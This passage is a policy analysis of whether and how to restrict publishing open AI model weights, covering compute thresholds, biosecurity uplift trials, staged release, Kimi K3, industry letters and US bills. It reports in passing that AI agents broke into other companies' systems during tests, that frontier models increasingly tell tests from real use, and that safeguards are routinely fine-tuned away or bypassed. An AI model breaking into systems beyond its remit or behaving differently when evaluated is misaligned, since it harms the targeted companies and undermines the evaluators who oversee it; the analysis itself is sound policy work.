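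NTIA wrote that counts of training operations give rough estimates of capability and can serve as "a first step to distinguish models that deserve further scrutiny", but it did not propose a number above which publication should stop. It expected any numerical measure to go out of date, and noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, although only the larger model met the size test in Biden's order. Compute and parameter count were two of ten factors it wanted officials to consider, along with others such as the training data, the number of users and measured performance on particular tasks.

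The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Most research covered models that were already public and offered little evidence about future ones. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model had been released. It proposed a repeating cycle in which officials would collect evidence through audits, research and indicators for each risk, compare those indicators with thresholds set in advance, and act when the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. They would also track the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open one.

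NTIA illustrated the cycle with a grid for weapons. One axis shows who could build a weapon with a model's help, from someone with a specialised doctorate to an average adult, and the other shows where that person could get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. If a model enabled someone with a master's degree to build a weapon using materials from an unregulated specialist supplier, the government would consider restricting either the weights or the materials. The grid doesn't include training compute, and for some risks the better remedy is a measure unrelated to AI, such as restricting materials.

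### What the biosecurity studies measured

Filling in such a grid requires evidence of uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than without it. In 2023 Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, ran a hackathon in which participants tried to learn how to obtain a pandemic virus. They put openly malicious questions to the standard Llama-2-70B and to a "Spicy" version that the organisers had tuned to stop refusing. The researchers concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however well developers had safeguarded them. But the hackathon had no internet-only group, so it could not show what either version added to a web search.

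The research institute RAND included that comparison in its 2024 study of teams with and without a language model. Kapoor and colleagues report that having a model did not significantly improve the teams' access to the information needed for an attack. They also question whether a lack of information is the main obstacle.

More recent trials have found that language models have large effects on work done at a computer but small effects on work in the laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little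 difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Publishing weights adds less danger where a closed model's refusals are already this easy to get around.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with leading closed models as well, and switched off the models' safety classifiers. Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Benchmark scores would have suggested a much larger effect. METR (2026),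 whose researcher helped run the trial, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) calls lab inexperience a weak security strategy. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) supports this view with a reanalysis of the trial's transcripts and notebooks, which looked at a planning step that needed no manual skill. The original count had 56 people in the model group choosing correctly, but only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models. According to the reanalysis, 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the 2025 result probably understates how much current models can help a novice.

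Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI itself tested how dangerous an attacker could make them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology (with web browsing) and in hacking exercises. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), two questions guided the release. The first was whether an attacker's fine-tuning could bring the larger model to "High", a danger level in the company's own safety policy. The second was whether releasing that model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

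The answer to both was no. The fine-tuned model scored below o3, which was itself below High, and another open model already did about as well on most biology tests. But the margins were thin. James Zhang reports that on one test of practical biology knowledge, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of o3, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

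The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 trial in which 20 novices tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Some used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that served as the baseline, and the others used an early version of a new model, Beam. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one person earned about 85 percent of the K3 group's combined score. Beam's developer concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial cannot establish that because it was small and compared the two models only with each other.

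| Study | Participants | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | Hackathon entrants | The same model with safeguards | No measure of uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | Planning teams | Internet only | No significant gain |
| Wallace and colleagues, 2025 | None; tests on models | o3 and other open models | Below o3, near the best open models |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Internet only | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
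| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026 | 20 novices | Kimi K3 | Not statistically significant |

The three studies with an internet-only group have a proper baseline for measuring what language models add. A decision about publishing weights also requires a comparison with the models people can already use, and only the gpt-oss and Beam tests included one. None of the six studies compared a candidate for open release with both baselines, so regulators still lack a direct estimate of how much danger releasing a model's weights would add.

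### A release rule that depends on capability

Under a capability trigger, a developer could publish a model of any size unless tests showed that it exceeded a set level of danger. Developers of closed models already use such triggers to choose safeguards. In one trial listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4 improved performance 2.53-fold, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved it 1.70-fold. Anthropic placed Opus 4 under stricter protection partly because of its uplift trials. For an open-weight model, the equivalent response is to withhold or delay its release.

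The most detailed plan for such a rule is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It would have developers test after training and before release, and again after any material change to the training data, methods or tools. Outside auditors would need full access to the weights, because they have to modify the model as an attacker would. The results would place a model in a green zone (publish), a yellow zone (restricted or staged release) or a red zone (suspend release). The limits would be lower than for closed models, since a developer cannot add monitoring or block users once the weights are public.

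How much fine-tuning a test should allow for depends on the attacker testers have in mind. Most people could not retrain a frontier model themselves, but one professional team can remove the safeguards and post the result for everyone else to download, so testers should assume that team's skill even if they mainly worry about amateurs. It is also safest to assume that refusals offer no protection. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to last longer, because the model never learns it, but Wallace and colleagues found one version of this ineffective on gpt-oss, and a user can supply the missing information later.

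Tests can also miss abilities. In the computer-based trial, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so a trial with unskilled users can understate a model's abilities. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. According to James Zhang, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The burden of proof is therefore decisive. If regulators must show danger before they can stop a release, they will let through models whose dangerous abilities the tests missed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) would instead permit release only on credible evidence that the developer can effectively mitigate the risks. Applied strictly, that standard might block every frontier model, since Anthropic could not confidently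 rule out that even its closed Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

Testing a model after training is early enough for a rule about publication, because the results need only arrive before the weights are uploaded (theft of the weights is a separate risk). The developer will already have paid for training, however, and will be under pressure to release. Automated tests can run before a launch, but slow tests are harder to accommodate. Few developers would hold a model back for an eight-week laboratory trial and the analysis that follows.

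Foreign developers may decline to take part in testing. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A government could order hosting sites to remove untested weights, but Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. A compute threshold has the same weakness, and it also depends on compute figures that foreign developers often do not disclose. With tests, an authority can at least download a foreign model after its release, examine it and prepare defences.

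### Compute first, tests second

A two-stage rule would use compute to decide which models a developer must test, and the test results to decide whether it may publish them. Heim and Koessler's case for compute as a first filter supports this design, as does NTIA's "first step", and SB 1047 came close to it. Developers could book auditors before training begins. If an old model such as Llama 3.1 405B exceeded the threshold, its developer could still publish it after it passed the tests, whereas a ban based on compute alone would block it.

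However, tests cannot catch dangerous models that the first stage never selects, and a threshold of 10^26 would miss Kimi K3 and small biological models. Selecting a harmless model wastes some money and a few weeks, while overlooking a dangerous one leads to a release that nobody can undo. This is a reason to set the first threshold low, nearer 10^25 than 10^26, and to select models on other grounds too, such as strong benchmark results or training on sensitive biological data, so that low compute alone does not exempt a model. Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how an open model compares with the best closed ones. Open models that surpass them would get the heaviest testing and an outside audit, and those well behind would get light checks.

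### Staged release

Under staged release, a developer opens access gradually and publishes the weights last. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 because of concerns about dual use. It first let selected security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then offered broader access through its own service, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Before publishing the weights, the developer can see how people use or abuse the model and can still withdraw it. Defenders also get time to fix the flaws the model finds.

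Staged release, in which the developer hosts the model before publishing its weights, works best as an addition to tests. During the hosted stage, the developer's filters are running and attackers cannot freely change the weights, so a few months without incident are weak evidence of what a copy with its safeguards removed could do. The developer also needs to decide in advance which findings would stop it from publishing the weights, or staging only delays publication. But when a test result is borderline, staging gives up far less than a permanent ban, and outside researchers can still study the model in the meantime.

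Closed models already provide an unplanned first stage of release for the whole field, because open models usually match their abilities later. NTIA calls this delay a policymaking runway, and Casper and colleagues estimate it at 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz estimates that Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models by only four to six months, while Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after their last laboratory session. With so short a gap, an open model as capable as the closed models used in a laboratory trial could be released before the trial's results are published.

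## Who wants limits on open release, and what governments have decided

Most people who want limits on open release want models to be tested before publication, and few would ban publication above a fixed number of training operations. Their opponents object to the cost of testing, to liability for what others do with a published model, or to officials having any say in publication. Many people on both sides have money at stake.

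### Irreversible release and concentrated power

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, but they disagree about open weights. Hinton has compared publishing the weights of a large model to letting people buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. Few groups can afford to train a frontier model, just as few can obtain the fissile material for a bomb, but once the weights are public, an attacker only has to fine-tune them, which can be done cheaply. Training compute is relevant because it measures the barrier that publication removes, but his argument also depends on evidence of what the model can do.

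Bengio has supported open-source software for most of his career and thinks publishing models has done more good than harm so far. He expects the balance to change as models improve. Because nobody can undo a release, he does not want developers to decide alone whether to publish a model. He and Hinton supported SB 1047.

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, worries more about concentrated power. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants and does not want a few companies to control them. He also doubts that today's language models are close to the abilities Hinton and Bengio fear, and he would regulate applications rather than research. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon dangerous abilities will arrive. If they are decades away, releasing a model now carries little risk, even though the release cannot be undone.

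In October 2023 LeCun signed a joint statement from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, which called openness "an antidote, not a poison". The signatories argued that outsiders can examine open models and find faults that a closed developer would miss or hide. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts most published weights, during a test. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. The leading American closed models could not tell defender from attacker and refused to process the evidence. The incident supports letting defenders run capable models themselves, but it is weaker evidence on whether attackers would gain more from the same weights.

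### What the companies sell

Meta was long the largest American publisher of weights. In a 2024 essay, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that publishing models costs Meta little because it does not depend on selling access to them, and that he did not want to build on a platform a competitor controls. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. The company released Llama 4 with open weights in April 2025, but it has since kept some models closed and now seems to decide model by model. It released one of the closed models, Muse Spark 1.1, through a paid service in July 2026. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2.

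OpenAI has changed its position more than once. In 2023 it advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS. In 2025 it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. By September 2026 it was asking Congress for mandatory rules based on capability, which would require models to pass evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Google publishes its smaller Gemma models and keeps its main Gemini models closed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said he worries about bad actors getting hold of open models that nobody can withdraw. Anthropic has published no open-weight models. All three companies sell access to closed models, and free downloads compete with that business.

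The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues that rules deterring open release would hurt competition. It says startups that cannot afford to train a large model can now adapt a published one, and under such rules they would have to rent from a few large suppliers. The firm invests in such startups, so it stands to gain from the policy it supports. Nearly every company in the dispute has a similar interest, which is more a reason to check their evidence than to dismiss them.

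### Two objections to SB 1047

SB 1047's compute threshold and its treatment of derivatives drew different critics, though opponents often attacked the whole bill at once. A different compute threshold would not have satisfied Sara Hooker or Governor Newsom. Hooker had argued against compute thresholds in general in the summer of 2024, and Newsom repeated part of her argument in his veto message when he complained that the bill ignored small, specialised models.

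Meta and a16z were more concerned that developers would be held responsible for other people's modifications. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded an AI startup with a16z's backing, shared this concern. She argued that such responsibility would make developers stop publishing models, and that universities would suffer most because they depend on published weights. A higher threshold would have met much of this objection in practice, since few open models would have crossed it, but it would only have postponed the problem.

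OpenAI opposed the bill for a different reason, saying that Congress rather than California should regulate frontier models. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including one to remove provisions for enforcement before any harm had occurred. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The critics of liability had more influence on later bills. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes state bills after SB 1047 as moving towards transparency and away from liability, partly in response to the controversy. California's SB 53 kept the compute threshold but dropped the limit on release. A compute threshold is evidently much easier to accept when crossing it only triggers transparency requirements.

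### Washington before and after Kimi K3

The Trump administration at first encouraged open release. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and promised a supportive environment for open models. The administration also fought state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a shift in the administration's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented cyberattack abilities.

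Executive Order 14409 followed on June 2. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and two other agencies to develop classified benchmarks for identifying a "covered frontier model". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of models, so developers still decide whether to publish.

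On July 16 Moonshot released Kimi K3, at first as a hosted service. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of accessing export-controlled Nvidia chips through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". ComplexDiscovery reports that a Moonshot executive had already denied distillation, and that several researchers doubted there had been enough time to distill the model on the alleged scale. Moonshot published the weights on July 27.

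The accusations concerned how Moonshot had built K3, not what an attacker could do with it. If they were true, sanctions might punish theft and protect Anthropic's investment, but an equally capable model that Moonshot had trained honestly would have been just as dangerous to publish.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

Companies that build on Chinese models feared a ban. On July 22 the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 startups, wrote to President Trump that a ban would raise small companies' costs and entrench a few American suppliers. Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

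The first version of the letter had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and a16z. OpenAI and Google joined within a day, and the total reached 77 by the following Tuesday. Nvidia gains when customers host models themselves, because it sells the chips that run them. The signatories also argued that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. The escape of OpenAI's test agents was a recent example. But the word "premature" left room for restrictions backed by evidence, which may be why companies with such different policies could all sign.

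Anthropic and Amazon did not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 that his company had never advocated a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He accepted that open release helps competition but disputed that it reliably favours defenders. He proposed tighter controls on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, instead of restrictions on openness.

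Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, answered that the company merely wanted to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. The charge fits two of the three proposals, because controls on chips and distillation would slow the Chinese laboratories that publish the strongest open models and compete with Anthropic. It fits the testing proposal less well, since that would bind Anthropic too. But testing could still burden open developers more, because an open developer that fails may have to keep its weights private, whereas a closed developer can add filters and try again.

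### The August exemption

In early August the administration reportedly excluded American open-weight models from its new review of frontier models. In *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, Hess (2026) added that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. MacCarthy understood the exclusion to cover Chinese models too. He called the review voluntary in name only, since a company that refused to cooperate risked export controls or other intervention.

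MacCarthy considers a ban on open models a terrible idea, but he thinks the exemption from review is a mistake. Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a test, and he sees no reason why Meta should skip a review of Muse Spark 1.2 because it plans to publish the weights. A common objection is that reviewing open models is pointless when users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy replies that attackers can also defeat the safeguards on closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. That reply is only partly convincing, because the developer of a closed model can cut off customers who do this. A better answer is to test the open model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

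It is unclear whether the exemption still holds in December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that the administration's current approach amounts to requiring approval before release, and that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Both suggest a stricter system than the one Hess described, but neither shows that it now includes open weights. Developers may have to ask the White House which rules apply before they publish a powerful model.

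### The bills before Congress

Congress could replace this informal system with a statute. Three serious bills were under consideration by December 4, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft in the autumn.

| Proposal | Models covered | Who evaluates them | How the government could stop one | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic draft | Above 10^25 FLOP | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | By persuading a federal court | Overrides frontier AI laws |
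| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 operations (July text) | Independent organisations | Commerce Department can block it | Revised bill keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent organisations | By refusing approval before release | Keeps stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models | Government staff inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block it | Keeps stronger ones |

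Anthropic's draft has the lowest known compute threshold and the weakest power to stop a model. The government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. The Commerce Department would then have to petition a court for an order. The court would not defer to the department's judgement and would have to consider the order's harm to the developer and users.

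Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that safety advocates criticized both this procedure and the lack of any standards for evaluators. For open weights the main problem is timing, since a court order cannot recall copies. The draft would work for an open model only if the evaluation and the court case came before the weights were published, and an evaluator who visits periodically might arrive too late.

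David Sacks, the technology investor Trump had chosen as his AI adviser, wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that a threshold of 10^25 would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point about cost, since a well-funded startup can afford the roughly $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a run of that size. The European Commission uses the same threshold and has said it is reviewing it. But raising the threshold to 10^26 to spare startups would almost certainly exclude Kimi K3 too. A lower threshold with a cheap first test would address Sacks's complaint better than a higher threshold.

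The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with publication most explicitly, at least in the July version that the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced. It counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment, and it lists "releasing a model weight" among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had sold a model through a closed service for a year could not simply rely on its old assessment when it decided to publish the weights.

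However, a licensed outside organisation would assess only "very large" developers, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A smaller company could publish an equally dangerous model after a lighter check. Under the text, risk is weighed against the model's benefits, and information does not count if anyone can find it in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This resembles the internet baseline in the uplift trials. A developer could not excuse dangerous information by pointing out that an older open model already supplies it. However, another clause covers only weapons assistance "that is not publicly available", and the developer's lawyers might try to use that wording to make this argument.

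The bill would require officials to review the threshold at least every two years and take better algorithms into account, but they could only raise it. That is the wrong direction for open weights, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

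Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Prior approval suits open weights better than a court order after release, but it would give officials the most power over publication. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release. Its sponsors describe the draft as a minimum standard that states may exceed (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

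Neither that announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues reports a compute figure or a separate rule for published weights in the MONITOR or SAFE AI bills. Two parts of the SAFE AI draft could still matter a great deal to open developers. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which reopens the SB 1047 question of who is liable for a model after someone else modifies it. It would also let a Commerce Department centre, CAISI, require limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is such an input, so the centre could in principle limit the compute used in training, whether or not the developer planned to publish the weights. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, several times as long as open models take to match the best closed ones.

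### Is a release licence a limit on speech?

If the United States required a licence to publish weights, the rule would probably be challenged under the First Amendment. Opponents could cite the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician whom the government required in the 1990s to get a licence before publishing encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the code was speech and the licence was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. A second appeals court agreed in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code.

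Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because programmers write and read code to exchange ideas, while hardly anyone reads the billions of numbers that training produces. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. A government defending a limit on weights would likewise argue that the limit targets what the weights do. Researchers could reply that they study weights directly and publish them to share their findings.

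Free-speech doctrine is hardest on rules about content, so it helps a compute threshold that it applies regardless of a model's output. But even a neutral rule must not burden much more speech than it needs to, and a ban based on compute alone would cover harmless old models. A capability test is more precise, although testing whether a model can explain virology looks more like a rule about content. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement is the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. Anthropic's draft is safer because it requires the government to prove its case to a judge, a requirement that safety advocates dislike.

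### China's releases and the futility argument

China regulates AI services offered to the public more closely than the release of model weights. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers whose services can influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures mostly concern the content that chatbots produce for the Chinese public. They set no compute threshold, and they exempt research and development that does not provide services to that public.

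Chinese laboratories have become the usual source of open weights for developers around the world, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The paper proposes a legal safe harbour to encourage American publishers of open weights. Openness suits the Chinese laboratories commercially. Moonshot's licence for K3, for example, lets people download and fine-tune the model, but a company that earns a lot by reselling it as a service needs a separate agreement.

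Critics therefore call an American limit futile. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that weights spread worldwide within minutes and that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face and run large models on rented servers, and American law can reach both. His reply is strongest for a model the size of K3. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, so holding them in memory would take about twenty 80-gigabyte chips. A small criminal group would find that hard to arrange discreetly, but a foreign intelligence service would not. Either could run a smaller model distilled from K3 without much trouble.

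The value of a domestic limit depends on how the restricted model compares with foreign ones. Stopping an American company from releasing a model weaker than K3 would protect almost nobody and would send users to Moonshot. A limit is more useful when the model is well ahead of every foreign model available for download, because it keeps new abilities from attackers until someone else releases a match. Based on Mowshowitz's estimate of K3's lag, that would take only a few months, though defenders could use the time.

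A longer delay would need China's cooperation. MacCarthy thinks this is feasible on narrow shared dangers such as biological weapons. He would also require safety testing for any model sold in the United States, foreign or domestic, and argues that exempting open models gives away this leverage. The requirement would affect Moonshot's paid services and its American business customers, but K3 could not be recalled, and a laboratory that did not want American revenue could ignore the requirement.
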